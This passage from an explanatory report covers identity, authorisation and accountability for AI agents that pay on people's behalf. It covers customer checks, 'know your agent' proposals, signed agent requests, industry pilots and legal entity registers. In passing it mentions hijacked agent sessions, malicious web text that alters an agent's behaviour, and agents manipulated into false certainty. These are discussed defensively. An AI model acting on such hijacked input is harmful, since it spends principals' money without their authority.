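# Identity and accountability for AI agents that transact on behalf of people

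## What has to be known about an agent that buys and pays for someone

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as purchases, with some freedom in how it does so. Agents now compare offers, fill in order forms and pay, often while the person they act for is busy with something else. Banks, merchants and courts need to find out whom the agent acted for, what that person allowed, and who bears the cost of a mistake. Finance has long used customer checks, company registers, powers of attorney and payment mandates to settle these questions for people and companies, and many of the proposals for agents start from one of these.

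Suppose Ana tells the assistant on her phone to book a return flight to Lisbon for the second weekend in May, for at most €400. The assistant hands the job to several booking agents. One of them finds a fare on an airline's website, enters Ana's name and card number, and buys a non-refundable return ticket for €385, but for the third weekend. Ana learns of this from the confirmation email.

The arrangement is plausible. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, describes a similar travel system. In that system, a supervisor agent waits for other agents to book the accommodation and then delegates the flights.

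Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that supplies and runs her assistant is its provider. The booking agent is a sub-agent, and it may well have a different provider that Ana has never heard of. The airline is the counterparty, the party that deals with the agent. Ana's bank issued the card and will probably hear her complaint first. If she had booked the flight herself, neither software company would have been involved.

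Lawyers use the word "agent" in an older sense, for a person or company with the power to bind someone else. A travel agency can be a legal agent and can owe Ana money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents are not legal entities, so her assistant can't be a legal agent or owe her anything. One of the people or companies involved will have to pay for the wrong weekend.

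### Four questions about one ticket

When a booking agent buys something for Ana, the buyer can be correctly described as a booking agent, a particular company's product, a two-minute-old session of that product, or Ana's representative. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, treats most of this as identity, which includes a lasting identifier for the agent, its operator, and the legal person ultimately behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that the identifier should single out an instance, roughly one user's session with the system. Thousands of customers may use the same booking agent on the same afternoon, and an attacker may have hijacked only one of their sessions. The product's name would not distinguish Ana's purchase from one made in the hijacked session.

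A name is also easy to copy. Requests between programs can carry a label naming the AI system that sent them, but any attacker can write the same label. Authentication tests whether the label is true. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 standards, papers and industry reports and judged authentication the most mature part of the field. But they warned that proving what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. An agent's behaviour can also change between the check and the purchase because of a new model version, altered instructions from the provider or malicious text on a web page, while its credentials stay valid.

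Authorisation concerns what the agent may do. The airline can be certain that it is dealing with the genuine booking agent, working for the genuine Ana, without knowing that she set a limit of €400. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* puts this as "capability is not authority". An agent with a card number and access to a checkout can buy a €2,000 ticket, whether or not anyone permitted it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented medical case. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary login details, and the portal gives it everything a physician could use, including a video that the agent cannot process because it handles only text. The agent produces a recommendation from the text alone, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. The login worked, but it gave the portal no information about the limits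 of the agent's abilities.

The remaining question is who is accountable for the result. Ana's ticket is useless, even though the agent was who it claimed to be and the €385 price would have passed a check against her €400 limit. She gave the dates in a spoken sentence to her assistant, and perhaps only the two providers can find out whether those dates reached the booking agent intact. Nothing so far determines whether Ana, one of the providers, the airline or the bank bears the loss.

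Technical papers tend to put something slightly different in this fourth place, namely evidence. South and colleagues list auditability, the ability to verify that claims and credentials remain unaltered. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, treats identification, authentication and authorisation separately. It then adds auditing and non-repudiation, which means records good enough that nobody can later deny an act. A flawless log might show that the booking agent misread "second weekend" and still not settle who owes Ana €385. The DRCF paper is firmer on the legal side, stating that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law. But with two providers and an airline involved, that principle alone does not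 establish which of them is responsible.

Accountability can also be settled before the other three questions. A contract could make Ana liable for everything done under her login, whoever or whatever did it, and the airline might then care less about the other questions. This is why bank terms on the use of agents matter.

### Signatures, credentials and access tokens

A digital signature depends on a pair of related keys, both long numbers. Ana's phone keeps one secret and can share the other, the public key, with anyone. The phone uses the secret key and a message to compute a string of characters, the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message. If somebody changes €400 to €4,000 in the message, the test fails, and computing a new signature that fits is impractical without the secret key.

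The test does not show whose key it is. Someone the airline trusts has to vouch that the public key belongs to Ana or to a given provider. A genuine ID can also be attached to a different agent. Chan and colleagues' paper on IDs distinguishes this attack from altering an agent's ID in transit and from forging an ID in another party's name. Encrypted web connections already protect against alteration, and signatures protect against forgery. But the signature remains valid when an ID is moved to another agent, so preventing that attack requires something that binds the ID to the particular agent or its output.

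A credential is a signed digital statement about someone or something that others can check. An auditor could sign one about a provider, or a provider could sign one about its agent. In the design by South and colleagues, the user issues a delegation credential, which contains the agent's identifier and properties, its permissions and their limits, and information about the user. Ana's credential might permit her assistant, until midnight, to buy one return flight to Lisbon for the second weekend in May for up to €400. An airline that received the credential could check the ticket against it before the sale. The airline would then catch the mistake about the weekend, provided that the booking agent passed the credential on and the dates were in a form the airline's software could process. Signed payment mandates apply this idea to the purchase itself.

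An access token is a piece of data that lets its holder use a service within stated limits and for a stated time. For example, when someone lets a new app read their calendar, they log in with the calendar company and agree to a list of permissions. The company then issues a token to the app, which never learns the password. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0. Like a hotel key card, a token works for whoever holds it unless extra precautions are taken.

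*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often impersonate their users, for example by operating a web browser as the user would, and that outside services cannot detect this. It proposes a token that identifies both the user who delegated and the agent that acts, so that the travel site's log would read "assistant, for Ana" instead of "Ana". Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords that several programs use at once, and the rest let them inherit the credentials of human staff. After an incident, a shared key shows little more than that some program in the company acted.

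### What a payment proves when the buyer is absent

When Ana buys a ticket herself, a card number or a login ties the purchase to an account. The account can be traced to her because the bank checked her identity when she opened it, as know-your-customer (KYC) rules require. If an agent uses the same card or login, its purchases can be traced to her in the same way. Chan and colleagues, in the infrastructure paper, therefore expect that what agents do on such services will be attributable to the user by default. They note two exceptions: some services have only pseudonyms for their users, and agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable system.

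On paper, then, the airline and the bank have lost nothing. The card is Ana's, and the bank knows who Ana is.

A person who types a card number under a summary of dates and price has had the chance to read the summary, but the bank can't infer this when an agent pays. Before agents, if Ana disputed a ticket purchase, the bank had roughly two explanations to choose between: she bought the ticket and regretted it, or a thief used her card. Neither explains the Lisbon ticket, because Ana handed over her card details on purpose and wanted a ticket, but not this one. The card number and login are identical in all three cases, so the bank can't use them to tell the cases apart.

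One response is to have the user approve high-stakes steps, such as a large irreversible payment, as OpenAI's early white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* suggests. The paper concedes that people who must approve many decisions will give each one little thought. For lower-stakes actions, it recommends a ledger that the user can read afterwards. It adds that actions that can only be reviewed later should be easier to reverse, a condition that buying a non-refundable fare does not meet.

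A different response is to enforce the spending limit outside the model. South and colleagues compare two ways of buying a flight. In one, the user pastes card details into the conversation and tells the agent to keep to a budget, so the budget holds only if the model is reliable and resists attack. In the other, a booking service stores the card and enforces a spending limit. The second is clearly better at stopping a €2,000 ticket, but either would allow Ana's €385 ticket.

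Shops currently seem to learn little about the agent behind most agent purchases. Forter screens online orders for fraud and tracks how agents check out at the merchants it serves. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that in the week of 23 November 2026, 80% of agent orders came from agents that browse the shop's ordinary pages and fill in the forms like a shopper. Only 20% went through a protocol, a checkout procedure made for agents. In early September, the ordinary pages had accounted for just 15%. Much of the increase is probably due to Muse, the personal agent that Meta introduced in September, which placed 53% of agent orders in the last full week of November. Some agents that use the ordinary pages can identify themselves by signing the requests they send, but the shop has to be equipped to check the signature.

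### Where the borrowing from finance began

The idea is older than shopping agents. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies verify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power for AI, and drew lessons from the history of such rules in banking. That scheme concerned the people who build AI systems. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) focused on what the systems do, and described identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Later that year, *IDs for AI Systems* listed financial transactions among the settings where identification seemed most warranted.

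"Know your agent", or KYA, is a slogan for proposed checks of who is behind an agent and what it may do. In *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, Ayers presents KYA as the successor to the "know your customer" (KYC) framework, which arose in the 1970s and 1980s, when money began to cross borders faster than trust could be established. Ayers runs Socure, a company that works on identity checks for agents, and so has a commercial interest in the comparison.

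Larger firms have since taken it up. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reported that the payments company Ant International began work with Mastercard and Visa in September 2026 on a common way to recognise trusted agents, through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. Zhuoqun Bian, who heads a sister company of Ant International, described the banks' problem as "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" These questions leave out who pays if the agent errs. The industry's technical protocols leave it out too, at least as *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises them: Google's expresses the user's authorisation in signed form, Visa's authenticates agents to merchants, and the one from OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe standardises the checkout.

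Public bodies are moving more slowly. The first stage of the project described in the NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues covers only agents inside organisations. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, and to the airline, Ana's booking agent is one of these. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments it received and still invites more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the page's term for AI).

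The sums that agents handle are small but growing quickly. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion, about 2,000 times as much. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season, which is consistent with Stripe's figure if there were almost none in 2025. Ayers's figure of $22 billion in online sales driven by agents by Black Friday 2025 almost certainly measures something else, such as purchases in which AI gave advice. Shoppers make a similar distinction between using AI for help and letting it pay. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions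 for them.

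## Customer checks and their extension to agents

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who Ana is and to monitor her account for as long as she has one. The same duties apply to payment companies and, in many countries, to lawyers and to firms that set up companies for others. The law makes these gatekeepers check people before serving them because anyone who wants to move money through the financial system has to go through one of them.

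National rules differ in detail, but the sequence of steps is much the same everywhere. Two customers of one bank can illustrate it, Ana and the small company running the booking agent that bought her ticket. The company needs an account to receive its commissions.

### What a bank does with a new customer

The bank begins with identification. Ana gives her name, date of birth, address and the number of an identity document. The booking company gives its registered name and number, its address and the names of its directors. At this point, these details are unverified claims. This step assumes that each customer has one legal identity, which existed before the account and will outlast it.

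In the next step, verification, the bank tests the claim against evidence that the customer did not write. It compares Ana's face, at the counter or on video, with her passport photograph, and gets an extract about the company from the public register. If these checks succeed, the bank concludes that the customer exists and that the applicant is that customer. This works for Ana because a government recorded her long ago and because nobody else can use her face. A company can't appear in person, so the bank also has to check who is applying in its name and whether the company has authorised them to do so.

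The bank must also find out who owns the booking company. A beneficial owner is a human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, and many countries set the ownership threshold at about 25% of the shares. Suppose Tomás owns 60% of a holding company, which owns half of the booking company. His indirect share is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, so he counts as a beneficial owner. The bank uses share registers, ownership charts and the company's own declaration to find each beneficial owner, whom it then identifies and verifies as it did Ana. This check works only if the chain of companies ends in people and the documents name the real owners instead of stand-ins.

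Sanctions screening compares all these names with lists of people and companies that governments forbid the bank to serve. Software looks for similar spellings, and staff use birth dates and nationalities to decide whether a match is the listed person or a namesake. The bank repeats the comparison when the lists change. Screening will miss a sanctioned person who acts through a friend who is not listed, because it only checks the names that the bank has.

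The bank then gives each customer a risk rating, usually a grade such as low, medium or high, based on the customer's country, line of work, source of money and expected payments. Ana, who has a salary and a rented flat, is rated low. The booking company, which receives thousands of small payments from abroad, is probably rated medium. The grade determines how much more evidence the bank demands and how often it reviews the file. The bank assumes that customers will behave roughly like others who fit the same description.

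Ongoing monitoring comes next. Software compares each payment with the customer's history and with known patterns of money laundering, such as a series of cash deposits just below a reporting limit. It sends alerts to analysts, who close them or investigate further. Monitoring relies on customers having regular habits. Ana's salary arrives once a month and she shops near home, so forty transfers in one night would stand out.

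If an analyst finds no innocent explanation, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with the government office that collects them. The bank needs only suspicion to file, and it must not tell the customer. The report contains the account holder's details and a description of the payments. It is useful mainly if investigators can find and question a person behind the account.

### How well this works for people and companies

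The weakest point in customer checks is often the company. A shell company has no real business, and if nobody recorded its owner, later checks can establish only its name. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how hard it is to get such a company. They posed as customers and asked firms that set up companies to form one anonymously, which international standards prohibit. According to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, they sent 7,456 emails from 21 invented people to 3,771 firms in 180 countries (182 in the original paper), in two or three rounds. Some of these people looked harmless, while others had the profile of a money launderer, a corrupt official or someone who finances terrorism. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to differences in the emails.

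Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity document. Findley and colleagues also found that many firms reacted little to obvious signs of crime, although the rules require them to be stricter with riskier customers. A later article from the same project, *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that wrote many of the standards, complied significantly less than firms in developing countries.

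The percentages are based only on replies. Some firms that ignored a suspicious email may have been refusing it, so the percentages probably overstate how many firms would have set up the company. The experiment also did not test whether a bank would have accepted the new company as a customer. Still, a criminal needs only one firm to agree and can easily email twenty.

The benefit of the whole system relative to its cost is harder to measure. Pol (2020) estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* that compliance costs exceed the criminal money recovered by more than a hundred to one, and that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. The percentage is rough because nobody knows precisely how much criminal money exists. The comparison also leaves out crimes that people did not attempt because they couldn't have hidden the proceeds, and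 convictions that bank records helped to secure. But even after a large correction, the system would still be expensive and recover little.

Confirming that an agent belongs to a company is of little use if the company is a shell. Customer checks are already expensive when a bank does them once per customer, so repeating them for every purchase an agent makes would be infeasible unless most of the work can be automated.

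### Two lists of checks for agents

"Know your agent" (KYA) is still a family of proposals, without a settled legal meaning. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* has one of the more detailed versions, with five checks and the evidence that each needs:

- Identity: who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it. The evidence is a lasting identifier and a record of the operator.
- Capability: what the agent can do. The evidence includes the model version, the tools it can use, its operating limits and a record of tests.
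- Authority: what the agent may do. Here the paper wants the mandate, the spending limits, a list of approved counterparties and a way to withdraw permission.
- Provenance: how a particular action came about, from the user's instruction through the data and tools involved to the receipt.
- Recourse: who can pause the agent, dispute what it did or put it right, and through which procedure or insurance.

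Ayers, writing for the World Economic Forum but stating his own views, lists four capabilities that a KYA system needs. It must establish who and what the agent is, confirm what it may do and for whom, keep someone accountable for each action, and monitor the agent's behaviour continuously. These capabilities largely overlap with the five checks in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*. The main differences are that Ayers does not list a test of the agent's skill, and that *Agent-to-Agent Finance* makes monitoring part of all five checks, because an agent may get a new model or new tools after it has passed.

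It helps to lay both lists against the steps of KYC.

| KYC step | Closest check on an agent | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A lasting identifier and a record of the operator | An agent has no identity until somebody issues one |
| Verification | A signature that fits a registered key | The test runs at each request, not once at the start |
| Beneficial owner | The legal person behind the agent | Two parties may fit: the provider and the principal |
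| Sanctions screening | None for the agent itself | Banks screen the people and companies, as before |
| Risk rating | Test records, operating limits, a trust score | The score concerns reliability as well as honesty |
| Ongoing monitoring | Monitoring of behaviour and of changes in version | Human habits no longer serve as the baseline |
| Suspicious-activity report | None; the nearest thing is a power to pause or dispute | Neither list includes a report to a public authority |

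The checks on people and companies carry over to agents almost unchanged, and Ayers insists that they must. In his view, even the strongest KYA system fails if the identity checks on the humans and organisations behind the agents are poor. The shell-company experiment supports him. Someone could buy an anonymous company from one of the careless firms and register an agent in its name. Every later check of that agent would then succeed without identifying any person behind it.

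The row about the beneficial owner is ambiguous when applied to agents. A bank looks through a chain of companies to find whoever owns or controls the customer. With Ana's ticket, the booking company controls the software, but Ana wanted the trip and will pay for it. Her bank has checked her but may never have heard of the booking company. If a system records only one of them, the other will be missing from the record when the ticket turns out to be wrong. Deciding what counts as one agent in such a record is a separate problem that matters for registers.

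### From one check at the start to a check at each payment

A bank can check Ana once when she opens an account and again every few years, because she remains the same person. But her permission for the Lisbon trip expires at midnight, and the booking agent may run on a different model next week. Some checks therefore have to move from account opening to the time of payment.

Singapore's central bank wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent carries out a payment or trade, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. The approach comes from a July 2026 white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, which the central bank wrote with eight financial companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. In *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), the law firm Rahmat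 Lim describes the approach as a proposal for a framework developed by the industry, so it is much weaker than the KYC rules, which are law.

Checking every payment is practical only if software does nearly all of the work. A computer can test a signature or compare a price with a limit in a fraction of a second, but judging whether a hotel is a sensible choice for a business trip is harder to automate. An IMF note on agents in payments separates three layers for this reason: forming an intention, authorising and controlling the payment, and settling it. Agents can improvise when they form intentions, but payment systems need fixed rules and predictable results.

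*Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes grading checks by risk. A small payment to an approved data supplier could go through automatically. A new counterparty, an unusual amount or a change in the agent's permissions would go to a person for review, and a severe anomaly would suspend the agent's authority. The paper also suggests using the agent's confidence to decide when to involve a person. Low confidence is an obvious reason, but very high confidence in an ambiguous situation may be one too, because an attacker can manipulate an agent into appearing certain.

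This resembles the risk rating in KYC, and at least one company sells it as a rating. Ant International's KYA system includes an "Agent Trust Rating", which determines whether an agent is trustworthy and how much it may do by itself, according to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*. Ant's rating would directly limit the agent, whereas a bank's rating of Ana mostly affects how closely the bank watches her.

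Fraud monitoring has to change because it looks for behaviour that doesn't seem human, and agents produce a lot of it. In Daly (2026), *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, Lev Brodsky, the chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, gives the example of a purchase at 3 a.m. from a rented server, with none of the usual signs of a person using a website. This looks like theft to a bank, but it may be normal for an agent. Years of records of Ana's shopping are of limited help in judging her assistant's purchases. Her bank would need records of the assistant, whose behaviour may change with its next update.

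Suspicious-activity reports are also organized around account holders. Suppose an attacker hijacks the booking agent and makes it buy the same useless insurance for 500 customers of 20 banks. Each bank would see about 25 unusual purchases by unrelated customers. Reports on individual customers would miss the common cause, and KYA, as *Agent-to-Agent Finance* and Ayers describe it, has no office that receives reports about agents. The agent's provider might notice first, but it isn't a bank and may have no duty to report.

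Agents could do the screening themselves. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* describes a hypothetical payment agent that, before sending money, pays a second agent to check a new counterparty against sanctions lists. The paper adds that somebody must be able to audit the result, because a missed match can have legal consequences. The bank or company that moves the money would presumably remain responsible for the screening, whichever software did it.

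### Checks that KYC never needed

A bank doesn't test whether Ana can read a timetable before it gives her a card, because if she books the wrong weekend, the mistake is her own. When she uses an agent, somebody else's software can make that mistake, so a counterparty or an insurer may well want to check the agent's capability to learn how often it happens. Financial firms do ask what customers know before selling them complicated investments, but they do this to protect the customer, and they don't ask when a customer buys a plane ticket.

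KYC already includes a limited check of authority. When someone opens an account in a company's name, the bank checks that the person has authority to act for the company, and it checks again when the company changes its signatories. An agent's authority, however, may change with every task. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 16 November financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised the problem of how a firm can verify that a customer's agent has authority to move money.

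Some of the five checks would have helped more than others with Ana's ticket. The identity check would have passed, and the authority check would have caught the mistake only if the airline had received a mandate with readable dates. A test record might have shown that the agent often confuses dates, but not that it would do so this time. Provenance would have shown afterwards which of the two agents got the weekend wrong. Recourse would have given Ana somebody to complain to, but not necessarily a refund.

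A person who wants to use a new online service opens an account, confirms an email address and enters a card number. An agent that needs one weather forecast from a service it has never used can't easily do that. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a protocol called KYAPay that puts verified identity details and payment information into a single signed token, so the agent can sign up and pay in one step. The service accepts an identity check that somebody else has done, much as a shop accepts a card without asking how the bank verified its holder. But a card network's rules protect the shop, and a small service that accepts such a token from a stranger would want similar protection.

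### How a shop recognises an agent

Shops have spent years learning to keep automated visitors out, because bots copy prices, buy up concert tickets and try stolen card numbers by the thousand. Forestell (2025), writing for Visa in *From bot to buyer*, acknowledges that agents' purchases often fit the patterns that older fraud systems are designed to block.

de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, measured how often this happens to agents that are open about what they are. They sent two automated visitors to 555 merchants' sites. One was a simple program and the other an automated browser, and both gave their name and made no attempt to hide that they were automated. At 105 sites, or 18.9%, neither could read even the home page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for the 35 travel sites, which is bad news for anyone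 who wants an honest agent to book a flight. These visitors named themselves with a label that anyone could copy, so the result does not show how a shop would treat an agent with a better form of identification.

A provider might have reason to prefer that its agent pass for a person, and the issue has already reached the US courts. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues mention a retailer that obtained a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent working inside its users' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to use a label that would have identified the agent. A federal appeals court vacated the injunction in August 2026.

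Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to give agents a reason to identify themselves honestly. It lets a shop distinguish agents that Visa has approved from other automated visitors. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the shop needs to know whether the agent is recognised, whether it acts for a particular, authenticated user, and whether that user has instructed it to buy.

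Well before any purchase, the agent's provider applies to Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme, and Visa vets the agent. An approved agent gets a pair of keys for digital signatures. The secret key stays on the agent's side, and the public key goes into a directory that Visa runs. Lohe and Allen describe the next steps in *Securing agentic commerce*. They work for Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites and helped Visa develop the protocol.

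After these steps, the booking agent opens the airline's fares page. To do this, its software signs a short message, called a web request, and sends it to the site. The signature covers the airline's web address, the particular page, the key's number and a random string that the agent has not used before. It also covers a start time and an expiry time, which are an hour apart in Lohe and Allen's example. A tag marks the purpose of the visit as either browsing or paying.

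The airline can test the signature itself or leave that to a company such as Cloudflare. Cloudflare first checks that the request has a signature. It reads the key's number and fetches the key from the directory if it doesn't already have it. It checks that the signature has not expired and that the random string is new, since a repeated string would mean that somebody had copied an earlier request. It then checks the tag, builds the text that the agent should have signed, and uses the public key to test the signature against that text.

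If Ana has consented, the agent can also send information about her, such as an identifier linked to her account with the airline, a reference to a card the airline has on file, a loyalty number or an email address. The airline can then treat the visit as one from a known customer and fill in its forms in advance.

The design's greatest practical strength is probably that shops don't have to rebuild their checkouts to use it. Cloudflare planned a ready-made rule that would let a shop admit all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard while still blocking other bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same kind of signed requests with its own directory, and American Express has chosen the same foundation.

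### What the signature does not show

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard for signing automated requests. Its September draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), explains that a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a particular web address signed the message. It does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can switch to a new address, and the draft does not try to prevent this.

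Visa's vetting is supposed to fill part of the gap. Visa acts as a gatekeeper by deciding whose keys enter its directory, but it does so under its own programme, not a legal duty to check agents. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reported at the launch that the company did not disclose its criteria, how many agents it had approved or how long approval takes. An airline that accepts an approved agent is therefore relying on a check it can't inspect. The shell-company experiment is a warning about gatekeepers in general, but it applies only partly to Visa. Thousands of firms compete to sell companies, and a careless one may win business that way, whereas Visa has one programme and would put its whole brand at risk by being careless.

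Visa goes further than the draft standard and says a merchant can verify that the agent has the user's permission to act. The signature alone cannot support that claim, because the booking agent made it with its own key, not Ana's. It shows at most that the agent claims to act for her. The signature is tied to a "specific action", but that action is only browsing or paying, so a request to pay for the third weekend would pass as easily as one for the second.

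The signature also doesn't necessarily preserve what the agent ordered. When a browser sends a completed form, the entries often travel in the body of the request, and in the draft by Meunier and Major the signature doesn't cover the body unless the agent adds a digital fingerprint of it. Encryption protects the form on its way to the airline. But if Ana later claims that the agent entered the right dates and the airline changed them, neither side can use the basic signature to prove what the agent entered. Signed payment mandates address this more directly.

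Most of the agent orders that Forter counted came through shops' ordinary pages, where a signature helps only if the provider has registered its agent and the shop, or a company acting for it, checks the signature. An unregistered agent with no history of good or harm looks the same to the airline as a bot that scrapes prices. A registered agent can still do damage under a valid signature.

### Pilots and a common framework

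The pilots of late 2026 were between companies that already knew each other, which made their setting easier than Ana's. Daly describes two of them.

Visa ran a live pilot with BILL, whose software handles invoices for buyers, and Billtrust, whose software handles them for suppliers. After the buyer approves an invoice, an agent starts the payment. Billtrust uses the Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent, and BILL then completes the payment. The approved invoice already fixes the amount and the payee, which limits the mistakes the agent can make.

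The other pilot gave the agent more to decide. Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, worked with Hyundai Card, a South Korean credit card company. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro account in Frankfurt and could request currency trades to keep enough money in it. Hyundai Card had set limits in a digitally signed mandate. For each request, Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and checked the trade against the mandate. An agent on the Kinexys side then carried out the trade, passed it to a person or refused it. This comes close to the check at each payment that Singapore's white paper calls for. The first phase involved one agent on each side, and Kinexys plans to add more later.

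Daly gives no figures for the number of payments, errors or refused requests. The pilots therefore show that the parts can work together, but not how often the checks catch a bad payment or stop a good one. Brodsky expects that until payment and fraud systems have KYA built in, agents' payments will remain limited to cases that a person has approved beforehand. Benson Wong of JPMorgan Private Bank told Gordon that he had never seen an agent's technology lead to a bad outcome, and that the trouble was always in the processes, compliance and controls around it.

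A provider that wants its agent to pay by card and by digital wallet currently needs separate approval from each network. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International each have their own protocol, and their joint work is meant to reduce the duplication. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), the companies' press release, lists three elements. Each agent would be linked to a validated operator, cardholder or business, and would have to meet shared security and behavioural requirements. The networks would also monitor each agent's transactions continuously and consider the results in its certification.

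These elements correspond fairly well to identification, risk rating and monitoring in KYC. The word "or" in the first element leaves the old ambiguity in place, because the booking agent could be linked either to Ana or to the company that runs it. None of the three elements covers what Ana allowed the agent to do. Mastercard deals with that in its own protocol, Verifiable Intent, but the release contains no common rule for permissions or disputes.

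The release also contains no technical specification, timetable or results. Each network still does its own verification and makes its own decisions. The booking company could meet every shared requirement and win Visa's approval, and Mastercard could still reject its agent.

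## Registers of legal entities and of agents

Every bank, exchange and regulator once had its own number for a firm, and different databases often spelled the firm's name differently. Agents now have much the same problem with the card networks' separate directories.

The lack of a common code for organisations became expensive in September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Lehman had traded through subsidiaries all over the world, and its trading partners and their regulators had to work out which names belonged together before they could add up what the whole group owed. The G20 governments later backed a single worldwide code for organisations, the legal entity identifier (LEI). The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit based in Basel, has managed the system since 2014. A committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversees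 it.

### The code and the record behind it

A company that wants a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) applies to an issuer accredited by the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF). The issuer checks the application against the local business register and assigns a code of 20 letters and digits, in the format set by ISO 17442. The first four characters show which issuer assigned the code, and the next fourteen distinguish the company from the issuer's other customers. The last two are check digits, which catch typing errors.

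GLEIF's own LEI is 506700GE1G29325QX363. Its check digits, 63, follow from the other eighteen characters in three steps:

1. Replace each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z. G becomes 16, E becomes 14, Q becomes 26 and X becomes 33, so 506700GE1G29325QX3 turns into 50670016141162932526333.
2. Add two zeros at the end and divide by 97. The remainder is 35.
3. Subtract the remainder from 98, which gives 63.

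A computer tests a complete 20-character code by replacing the letters with numbers and dividing the result by 97, which must leave a remainder of 1. Mistyping one digit changes the number by between 1 and 9 times a power of ten. Because 97 is prime, it never divides such an amount evenly, so the test always catches the mistake. The test doesn't protect against fraud, since anyone can calculate check digits or copy a real code.

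Each code leads to a public record. The "who is who" part gives the organisation's official name, legal form, address and number in the local register. The "who owns whom" part names its direct and ultimate parents, meaning the organisations that include it in their group accounts. It does not list human owners, so the bank would still have to find Tomás, who indirectly owns 30% of the booking company, by other means.

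An organisation must renew its legal entity identifier (LEI) every year by paying a fee and having its record checked again. If it doesn't, the code stays the same but its status changes to "lapsed", meaning that nobody has confirmed the details recently. By the mid-2020s, more than two million organisations had obtained an LEI, and a large minority of the codes had lapsed. Many firms get a code only because a rule forbids them to trade without one, and they have little reason to pay again after the trade. This is a discouraging precedent for a register of agents, because an agent's details can change every week.

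### From a public code to a chain of signatures

Because LEIs are public, an impostor can type the booking company's code into a form. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is meant to prevent this. GLEIF introduced it in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *GLEIF to integrate its vLEI into Finternet Lab's tools*. It is a chain of signed credentials:

- GLEIF is at the top. Its representatives verify the identity of firms that want to issue vLEIs, as GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0* (2026) explains, and each firm that passes receives a credential as a qualified issuer.
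- The qualified issuer gives the organisation a credential that contains its LEI.
- A further credential names a person and that person's role in the organisation. The role can be an official post, such as chief financial officer, or one that the organisation has defined for a particular purpose.

When the booking company's financial officer signs a payment order, the bank first checks the signature. It then checks who issued the credential for the officer's role, who issued the company's credential, and whether GLEIF approved the company's issuer. Identity Week's *ISO standardises GLEIF's digital organisational identity* reports that ISO has extended its LEI standard to cover these credentials.

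The chain shows that the company is registered and that a particular person may sign in a particular role, but not who ultimately profits from the company. A shell company with valid registration papers could probably get a vLEI, although the credentials would at least lead to a person whose identity somebody had checked.

### An agent as the last link

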